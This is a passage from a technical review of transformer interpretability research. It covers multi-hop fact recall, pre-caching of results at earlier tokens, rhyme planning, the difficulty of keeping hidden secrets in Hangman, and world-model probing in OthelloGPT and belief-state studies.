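The third condition is the strongest evidence of chaining. The model can't have memorised the answer, since the woman doesn't exist and no training text mentioned her together with Scala's creator. It also recalled the second fact only about 65% of the time, which limits how well it could do. Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one natural fact makes such a difference. Pretraining may store well-known facts at several depths and in a form that the network can use partway through a computation, but their experiments don't test this.

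### Three and four hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues extended the training studies to longer chains. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, linked by 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". They trained each model on all the individual facts plus a sample of questions with two, three or four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and then tested it on new questions of the same length.

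The models reached nearly perfect accuracy at all three lengths, but only with far more training questions for the longer ones:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Accuracy with that many | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

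Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten. In a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations, three hops took five times as many questions as two, and four hops took 20 times as many. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which fits the results, although three chain lengths are limited evidence for a trend.

Longer chains seem to need more training questions because there are more ways to combine relations. When every four-hop question used the same first two relations, the model needed only the 20,000 questions that had been enough for two hops. Training on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones, also reduced the four-hop requirement, from 2 million questions to 100,000. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. The model appears to have learned the first lookup in its lowest layers and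 then the later ones in the layers above.

In the four-hop model, probes could read all three bridge entities and the answer from the vector at the last token, but did poorly at other tokens. Yao and colleagues then replaced the vector at the last token with one from a question that differed in a single entity of the chain. Changing the first bridge entity had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in higher layers. This is the clearest example of a model resolving more than two hops in order. It also shows that the first lookup needn't happen at the name in the question, where it happened in the models that Biran and colleagues studied.

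But the task avoids the need for duplicate facts. The people belong to five levels, every relation leads from one level to the next, and every question starts at the bottom. Each fact is therefore always used at the same hop, so one copy at the right depth is enough. In ordinary text, the same fact can be needed at the first hop of one question and the third hop of another.

Yao and colleagues also prove that longer chains eventually require more layers. If attention follows the same pattern whichever person the question starts from, then for some sets of relations:

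$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits per number, d the vector size and H the number of attention heads. The bound grows in proportion to k but is extremely loose. With 32-bit numbers and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, it would not rule out a single layer handling more than 2 million hops. The patching results are much better evidence that these models use different layers for different hops.

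### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model computes the answer from the bridge entity, it must compute the bridge entity first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the bridge entity often doesn't come first. They gave GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B two- to four-hop questions about real entities, and kept those for which a model answered the full question and each separate hop correctly. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which they could read the first bridge entity at the subject (the entity named in the question) and the earliest layer at which they could read the answer at the last token.

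| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, average layer | Answer, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On average, the answer came first only in Llama 3's four-hop questions. But among the individual Llama 3 questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four. The paper says at one point that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true only of the averages.

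Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many related facts at once and select among them later. Some of this recall happens across layers, as MLPs at the subject add one fact after another. Some happens across tokens, as the words of the question make certain answers more likely before the model has identified every bridge entity. Attention in the deeper layers then picks out the answer. They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes, in lightly simplified notation:

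$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{hops}) \prod_i P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) + P(\text{direct})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct}) + \dots$$

The first term is the chain of lookups, where each entity e follows from the previous entity and a relation r. The second is recall of the answer directly from the question, which they compare to intuition. They think researchers have seen orderly hops because the chain is often the most likely route, especially in two-hop questions.

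To test whether the early recall matters, they ran each question a second time with noise added to the subject, then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disrupting the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. So information about the subject reaches the end of the question in the early layers and affects the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which answered more questions correctly, disrupting the last tokens had much less effect than disrupting the subject.

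The order in which entities become readable is weaker evidence than this. Patchscopes may miss a bridge entity that the model is already using, or recover an answer that the model isn't using yet. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that vectors from shallow layers can produce random text, which sometimes names a common country or city by chance. In GPT-J's three-hop questions, the answer first appeared at the subject around layer 2.6, but filtering out text unrelated to the question moved this to around layer 5.1 or 6.3, depending on the filter. The inversion in Llama 3's four-hop averages remained after either kind of filtering, although one narrowed the gap from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

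Even if the inversions are real, the models may still use the sequential route. An answer that appears before the bridge entity must have another source, such as a memorised association, but the model may still look up the bridge entity and use it to strengthen or correct that initial answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both kinds of route for the Dallas question, and the equation above includes both.

The results therefore count against the idea that models always resolve hops in strict order, but not against sequential lookups in general. They also weaken the evidence from back-patching, because Liu and colleagues can explain why it works without assuming that bridge entities are resolved late. In their explanation, putting a vector from a deep layer into an early layer strengthens the model's early recall of the answer.

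It is unclear whether the inversion persists once questions that models could answer from memorised pairs are removed. Liu and colleagues required the models to know each single fact, but they didn't remove questions whose subject and answer often appear together in training text. SOCRATES excludes such questions, but it contains only two-hop questions, and the inversion is strongest at four hops.

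## Results stored at earlier tokens and read back later

When models answer multi-hop questions, they use results stored at earlier tokens, such as a singer's identity at the end of a song title. But models are trained only to predict the next token at each position, so it isn't obvious why they would compute something at one token that helps with prediction at a later one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why earlier tokens hold information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help with the current prediction but will be useful at later tokens. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features most useful for the current prediction are often useful later as well. Either kind of feature can be a stored result, but only pre-caching uses computation that could have gone to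 the current prediction.

### Training a model that can't prepare

Pre-caching can arise because later tokens read the vectors at earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the computation at token i to reduce the error at token i and at every token after it. If $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the error at token j, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at token i, the total adjustment follows

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L}_j$$

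The terms with j = i train the model to improve its current prediction, and only those with j > i train it to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues removed the terms with j > i in what they call myopic training. The model still learns to use information from earlier tokens, but it isn't trained to make that information more useful to later ones. The difference in error between ordinary and myopic training measures how much pre-caching helps.

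They first built a task that should require it. A two-layer model reads a series of random numbers x and outputs a number y at each step:

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sin(10x_{n-1}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10}) & \text{with probability } p \\ x_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The input indicates which case applies. Computing one sine at each token in the first layer and adding up ten of them in the second is much easier than computing all ten in the last layer. With ordinary training, the model learned the easier method. After the first layer, probes could read the sine of the current number but not of earlier ones, and after the second layer they could read all of them. With p = 0.3, the model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. The model computed the sines in advance even with p = 0.01, when each had about a 90% chance of never being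 needed.

The difference was small on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a version that was given only the current token. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little to read back, and then fell behind.

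They also measured how much worse the ordinary model predicts the current token because it prepares for later ones. They trained a second network to predict each token using the ordinary model's vectors for all the earlier tokens, so the second network did not need to prepare for later tokens itself. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Models of this size therefore seem to leave mostly breadcrumbs, which are results computed for the current token that also help predict later ones.

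Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters up. However, Wu and colleagues only fine-tuned these models myopically after ordinary pretraining, so some of the gap could come from disrupting features that the larger models had learned to rely on. The gap is also an average over all tokens, so it could miss preparation that is rare but important.

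The effect was much larger for multiplication. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models on 10 million problems with numbers of up to eight digits and no written steps. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model but hurt the myopic one, whose accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. They attribute this to the ordinary model doing intermediate work at the padding tokens. Training doesn't encourage this in the myopic model, because the work doesn't help it predict the next zero.

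### Partial paths in a tree search

In *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues examined a model in which the stored results are easier to identify. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links between parents and children, then gives the goal and the root. The model then writes the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees.

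At each fork, the model must know which branch leads to the goal before it writes the next node. It finds out by searching backwards, which is simpler because each node has only one parent:

1. In layer 1, attention copies each parent to the token for its child, so that this token holds the whole link. It also copies the goal to the last token of the prompt.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last token finds the link that leads to the goal and copies the parent.
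3. Each later layer finds the parent of the node that the previous layer added.

If the path is A → B → C → G, layer 2 adds C, layer 3 adds B and layer 4 adds A. With six layers, the search can climb at most five levels.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the head only contributes that node, the swap should make no difference. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

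For paths longer than five steps, the model also searches from other nodes. It runs these searches at what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which carry no information the model still needs, such as commas and tokens whose content it has already copied elsewhere. Suppose the search at the last token has found B → C → G, and a register token holds A → E → B. The model can then copy the second path to the last token and join the two at B, so the search moves up several levels at once.

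The commas in the list come before the goal in the prompt, so a partial path stored there can't depend on the goal. The model has to build it in case it turns out to be useful, which looks like pre-caching.

After layer 4, a probe could read the expected partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false links) of about 93%. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at the register tokens with vectors from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away and very little effect at five, but it significantly changed the predictions for longer paths. So the model stores the partial paths and uses them when a path is too long for the direct search to finish within the available layers.

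As a fallback, the model's last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own, which is often a good guess on long paths. The analysis covered only prompts that list the tree's links from the bottom up, and a model trained only on tree search may not resemble a language model. Still, the analysis shows that training can produce a working memory at earlier tokens without anyone designing one.

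### Partial products in multiplication

Long multiplication needs many intermediate results. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. At first, the training examples included written steps. With each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of those steps, until only the problem and the answer were left. The final model got every test problem right without writing any steps.

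Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be the units digits of the two numbers, $a_1$ and $b_1$ the tens digits, and so on. Each digit c of the answer then comes from a sum of products plus a carry:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10$$

For the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, the products are 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The tens column adds up to 16, so it carries 1. This brings the total to 19, so the digit is 9.

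The model writes the answer from the units digit upwards. In layer 1, its heads attend to pairs of digits at many different tokens, mostly before the model needs those pairs. In layer 2, the heads at the position that predicts an answer digit attend to the tokens that hold the relevant pairs. To predict the answer's hundreds digit, for example, they attend to several tokens, including the second number's hundreds digit. At that token, one layer-1 head has attended to the two tens digits, and another to the first number's units digit and the second number's hundreds digit. These pairs give two of the three products needed for the answer's hundreds digit, and the layer-2 heads get the third product and the pairs needed for the carry from other tokens.

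Bai and colleagues describe this as caching the partial products and retrieving them later. But each layer-1 head outputs a weighted sum of the vectors for its two digits. This sum identifies the pair but may not contain the product. The layer-1 MLP could multiply the digits before the result is stored, or the multiplication could happen after retrieval. Most of the evidence for caching comes from attention patterns. Probes also recovered the running total $\hat{c}_k$ accurately at the answer tokens, and changing a digit in the problem affected the expected digits of the answer. None of these tests alters a stored product to see whether the answer changes accordingly, so the evidence is weaker than the patching in the tree search.

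The same network trained without written steps got under 1% of problems right. It learned the first three digits and the last digit of the answer, but never the four in between. A 12-layer version did no better. Bai and colleagues then added a second training target that required two of the layer-2 heads to predict the running total. This raised the two-layer model's accuracy to 99%, still without written steps. So the network had enough layers for the task, but ordinary training didn't find the solution.

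That failure probably depends on the data. Wu, Morris and Levine trained an ordinary GPT-2-sized model on 10 million examples, including many with shorter numbers, while Bai and colleagues used 80,800. The GPT-2-sized model got four-digit products right essentially every time, with no written steps in its training data. The myopic model also reached 100% on four-digit products, so a 12-layer model doesn't need to pre-cache for problems of this size.

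### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

The best-known example in a commercial language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which also contains the Dallas experiment. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, because features for the sound of "it" had activated them.

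The researchers tried suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green" at different tokens. This changed the probability of the final word only at the line break. In 25 other poems, they added features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. It usually wrote a sensible line leading to that word. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for instance, adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

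The planned word also affected the words before it. In the original couplet, the features for "rabbit" helped produce the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model chose wording that led towards "habit" instead.

The interventions suggest that the model reads a planned rhyme from the line break, although it could have worked out the rhyme at the end of the line, since "grab it" is still in the text. Adding a feature at the line break shows only that later tokens can use it, so suppressing the planned word is needed to test whether they normally do. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed some of the features.

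In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, more clearly in larger models, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict definition, under which a plan must affect both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a plan to write "accountant" should make the model write "an" rather than "a". Some models met this definition in simple cases like this one. When writing couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

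How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on its task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from a formal grammar carried information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained on path-finding carried comparatively more about distant ones. As with the rhyme probes, this measures what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

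### A secret that isn't in the text

In all these examples, the model could in principle derive the result again from the text. The rhyme follows from the first line, and the products follow from the digits. But if someone asks the model to think of a secret, the model can't derive it again from the text, because the text doesn't determine the secret.

Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3, in its fast mode, to think of a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number fits those answers, so the model can't have been using a fixed one. Consistent answers would have been much weaker evidence that it was, because a model can reread its earlier answers and stay within the range they allow without having chosen a number.

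Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, make this argument precise. In Hangman, one player chooses a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Let H be the visible conversation so far and x the latest guess. If the model sees nothing else, its reply y comes from a probability distribution that depends only on those two things:

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$$

Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the next guess is Z. The right reply is "no" for the first word and "yes" for the second, but the model's distribution is the same whichever word is the secret one, so it can't guarantee the right reply in both cases. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no model restricted to the visible conversation can both keep the word secret and guarantee replies that fit a fixed choice.

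The proof assumes that the same conversation could occur with either secret, so it doesn't cover a model that derives its secret from the conversation by a fixed rule, such as always choosing "planet". That model could recompute its choice on every turn without contradicting itself. Passing a Hangman test therefore doesn't prove that a model stored a word, but failing one shows that it neither used a fixed stored word nor derived the same word each time.

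Baldelli and colleagues played four turns of Hangman with a model, then continued the conversation in separate copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five candidates all fit the clues, and one was the word the model had revealed. To pass, the model had to say yes to that word and no to the other four. A model that said yes to exactly one candidate at random would pass 20% of the time.

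They tested four open-weight reasoning models, with 50 games per model in each condition. In the first condition, the software deleted the models' hidden reasoning after each turn, so they saw only the visible conversation. In the second, it kept the reasoning. In the third, the models had a private note that they rewrote on every turn.

| Model | Visible conversation only | Hidden reasoning kept | Private note |
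|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The models could play the game once they had the word in writing. Four existing memory systems for language models scored no more than 14%. They are designed to retrieve what someone said earlier in the conversation, and nobody had said the word. In a second task, the models played a patient with a secret illness and scored between 2% and 26% when they had only the visible conversation.

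In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often answered yes to several words, while the 20B version tended to answer no to all of them, including the one it had revealed in the other copy. A model using a fixed word would have answered yes exactly once.

Commercial chatbots had the same problem in November 2025. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all agreed to play and answered a guess, but said when challenged that they had no word. The summary of Gemini 3's reasoning shows that it chose "GALAXY" on the first turn. On the next turn, it said there was no A in the word, because by then it was using "JUNGLE".

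The KV cache could hold a secret, so the architecture doesn't make this failure inevitable. The keys and values for a token stay the same as long as the text up to that token does. If the network chose "planet" while writing that it had thought of a word, that choice would remain available at those tokens for the rest of the game. The network could read it at every later token, though only in layers above the one that produced it. The choice could also vary between games, because it would depend on the exact wording of the reply, which is partly random. The KV cache is a function of the conversation, so a model that stored its secret there would be using the loophole in the proof.

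Low scores therefore mean that no stored result determined the models' replies, either because the models didn't store one stable word at the visible tokens or because later tokens didn't use it.

Reasoning models may well have chosen a word in their hidden reasoning, but the software then deleted that reasoning. The models had to process the visible reply again without it, so the new keys and values for the reply can't contain any trace of the original choice. The test shows only that these models didn't settle on a stable word from the visible text.

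The same issue makes one of Mozer and colleagues' examples hard to interpret. Gemini 3's thinking mode chose 42 in its reasoning, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Mozer and colleagues treat the number as still part of the model's input, which would mean the model failed to read it back. But according to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns. If that happened here, the model no longer had the number in its input.

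Pretraining probably does little to reward committing to a secret. When a model trains on a transcript of somebody else's game, the text so far doesn't show which word that person has in mind. The best prediction of the next reply spreads the probability over every word that fits the clues, and settling on one word early would usually make it worse. Even in the couplet, where the first line narrowed the choice to a few rhymes, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break.

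## Telling a stored state from a distributed computation

When researchers changed the planned rhymes, the partial paths in the tree search or the singer's identity at the end of a song title, the output changed, so these count as stored results. Many claims that a model represents something rest on weaker evidence, often just an accurate probe. The three-line program shows what stronger evidence would look like.

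Suppose someone claims that a model reading `a = 3; b = a + 4; c = b * 2` stores b = 7 at the end of the second line. Four tests bear on this claim, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Decoding: a probe can read 7 from the activations at that site.
2. Editing: changing the 7 to a 9 there changes the answer for c from 14 to 18.
3. Consistency: if another line says `d = b + 1`, the same edit also changes d from 8 to 10.
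4. Blocking: erasing the 7 there stops the model from working out c or d, but has no effect on questions that don't need b.

A stored result should pass all four, while the other two routes should fail in different ways:

| Test at the second line | Stored there | Recomputed where needed | Distributed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode b | Readable | Readable only at the tokens that need it | Readable from several places together, or nowhere |
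| Change b | The answer changes to match | No change | The answer changes partly, or only sometimes |
| Use b twice | Both answers change together | Neither changes | The answers may change by different amounts |
| Erase b | Both answers fail | Both survive | Accuracy falls gradually as more sites are erased |

A model could also recompute b at the last token and then use it there for a few layers. The tests would then succeed at the last token but fail at the second line, so the result depends on which position researchers test.

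### How each test can mislead

A probe can do some of the computation itself. If the 3 and the 4 have both reached a token and a linear probe can read each of them, it can also read their sum by adding the two readings. Reading the sum would then show only that the inputs have arrived. A probe with a hidden layer can do much more than add. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained network or on shuffled labels. They also need to check how well guessing would score, as the boxes probes showed.

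Patching has a different weakness because it copies a whole vector, which may carry several values at once. Suppose we copy the state at the end of the second line from a run with a = 5, and the answer changes to 18. That state might hold b = 9, or it might hold 5 and 4 separately, with a later layer adding them. The same ambiguity applies to the saved partial products in the multiplication model, since those tokens may hold pairs of digits rather than products.

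One useful control is to copy the state from a program in which b is the same but the numbers differ, such as `a = 5; b = a + 2`. The answer stays at 14 if later layers read only b, but becomes 10 if they combine the 2 from the patched site with the 3 from the first line. An answer of 14 wouldn't rule out a site that holds both numbers. A more precise method is to change the vector only along the direction that a probe links to b, though a large enough change can override the model's normal computation.

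Partial effects are also easy to misread. For their permutation experiments, Li, Guo and Andreas measured patching with a normalised score:

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

LD is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the answer to the altered input. A score of 1 means restoring the activations fully brought back the original answer, and 0 means it did nothing. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the effect passes through the site, or that restoration works fully on some inputs and fails on others. In the parity-associative algorithm, restoring part of the sequence should work fully when the original and altered inputs have the same parity and fail when they don't, so the average is about 0.5.

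Consistency can fail even when a result is stored, because the model may keep more than one copy. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on invented facts needed some facts at two depths, and a model could similarly hold b in two places. If c and d read different copies, editing one copy would change only one answer.

Blocking can make a site look more or less important than it is. Erasing something can damage a model just because later layers have never received a vector like the one that results, which is why the test includes questions that don't need b. Other components can also compensate for the loss, so a site can look unimportant even though the intact model depends on it.

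### The board in Othello

Othello gives researchers an unusually clear state to look for. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips every opposing disc that lies in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and each move must flip at least one. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know who owns each disc on the board, but a transcript of the game lists only the squares played.

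Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

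Linear probes that predicted whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% of the time on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

That conclusion depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. The colours swap roles on every turn, so converting ownership to colour requires combining it with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do that, but one with a hidden layer can. The earlier probes were probably doing this small conversion themselves.

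The board also passes the editing test. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at the last token until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They then took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the moves wrongly included or omitted. The model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. A memorised link between transcripts and moves wouldn't help with impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that the model uses the board to choose moves.

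Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream. Changing one disc can make several moves legal and others illegal, so the low error counts are also some evidence of consistency.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, but shallow networks were worse at using them to choose moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on a mix of Othello variants. The probe directions for the classic game and a variant called DelFlank were only moderately similar, yet the classic probe could edit DelFlank boards with comparable accuracy. An intervention can therefore reveal a shared function that comparing probe directions misses. However, the paper made these edits at every layer, which it acknowledges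 may be too strong an intervention.

### A board rebuilt at every move

The Othello model can't update the board after each move of a whole game, as a person probably would, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the direction for a flipped disc brought the predictions closer to those for a board without the flip, reducing the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. An update would need these flips, but the access rule prevents the model from applying them to a finished board at the previous token.

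The model seems to compute the board from the list of moves instead. Empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays occupied once it has been played. Nanda and colleagues found that heads in the first layer pass along information about which squares have appeared in the transcript. From this, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy before the first MLP. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

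Ownership is harder, and the model appears to use many narrow rules for it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second-layer neuron that earlier researchers had found. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the new disc at A4 may have flipped the two beside it. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it can be wrong, and other neurons then have to outweigh it. Singh and colleagues also credit Maar, in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, with finding less local circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves.

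The edits also suggest that the model rebuilds the board state. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc at C4 in the fifth layer, and the probe showed the original disc again one layer later. They had to repeat the edit in the following layers to make it last. We'd expect this if each layer adds its own evidence from the moves, since editing the board leaves that evidence in place. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and suggest that the model may still be using information from earlier layers or repairing its own computation.

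So the board is a stored result in the narrow sense that it exists at the current token and the layers above use it to choose a move. None of these edits shows that the model computes the next move's board from this one.

### From the board to a legal move

Singh and colleagues went beyond linear probes by looking for the rules that turn a board into legal moves. For each MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when such neurons were replaced with the outputs of their trees. Removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

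They also tested individual rules. A move to a given square can be legal because of discs along a diagonal, for example, or along a row. They silenced the neurons whose trees matched one such pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees predict, but in most positions the model could still detect the legal move in some other way.

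Late in the game, the model may not need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where their probes read every square correctly with the earliest layer where the model's top guesses were all legal. From about move 30, the guesses were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when the probes had to read only 90% of the squares correctly, or only the squares that mattered for the legal moves. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may often be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the right neighbours.

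But the model was still using the board. Edits after move 30 still worked, giving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them. An early prediction shows that there is another route, but the slower route can still have an effect, as with answers that become readable before a bridge entity. By contrast, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared edits across layers and stages of the game, and found that they worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. The two studies used different measures, so they may disagree less than they seem to.

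### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Othello the moves determine the board exactly, but in other sequences an observer can often only estimate the state. For example, a process might repeatedly output 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching partway through and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the random bit is next. If they see 1 followed by 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token has a 50% chance of being 1 in both cases, but the cases are still worth distinguishing because in the first, the token after next is certain to be 0.

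An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state of the process and updates the whole list after every token:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the list of probabilities before token x. The matrix T contains, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of outputting x while moving from one to the other. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is the same kind of update as in a recurrent network.

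Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three possible tokens. If we plot each possible belief about the hidden state as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the model's 64-number residual stream to the triangle, and it reproduced the fractal closely, even when they fitted it on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal disappeared, so the pattern didn't come from the fitting method.

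A second process shows how a state can be spread across layers. It outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer can hold 36 different beliefs about it, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues couldn't read these beliefs accurately from any single layer, but they could from the joined activations of all the layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

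Probing one layer at a time would have missed this state. But a probe that reads every layer at once has access that no attention head has, because later tokens can read only one layer at a time, so it might assemble a belief that the model never uses as a whole. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the model uses the beliefs to make the updates. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly, although its beliefs can't be read linearly. Failing to decode a state linearly therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

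### How attention can produce a belief

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer computes these beliefs without updating them one token at a time. In a single-layer model trained on Mess3, the activations after the MLP formed a fractal that closely matched the ideal one. The activations between attention and the MLP formed a clearly different fractal.

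They explain the intermediate fractal by working out what attention can do when it considers each earlier token separately. If S is the hidden state at position d and z with index s is the token at position s, attention computes roughly

$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[ P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d) \right]$$

The model starts from the estimate it would make with no text. Each token then adds its own correction, computed as though it were the only token in the context. Corrections from more distant tokens are weaker because the process may have changed state since. In Mess3, they are multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.15, this factor is 0.55.

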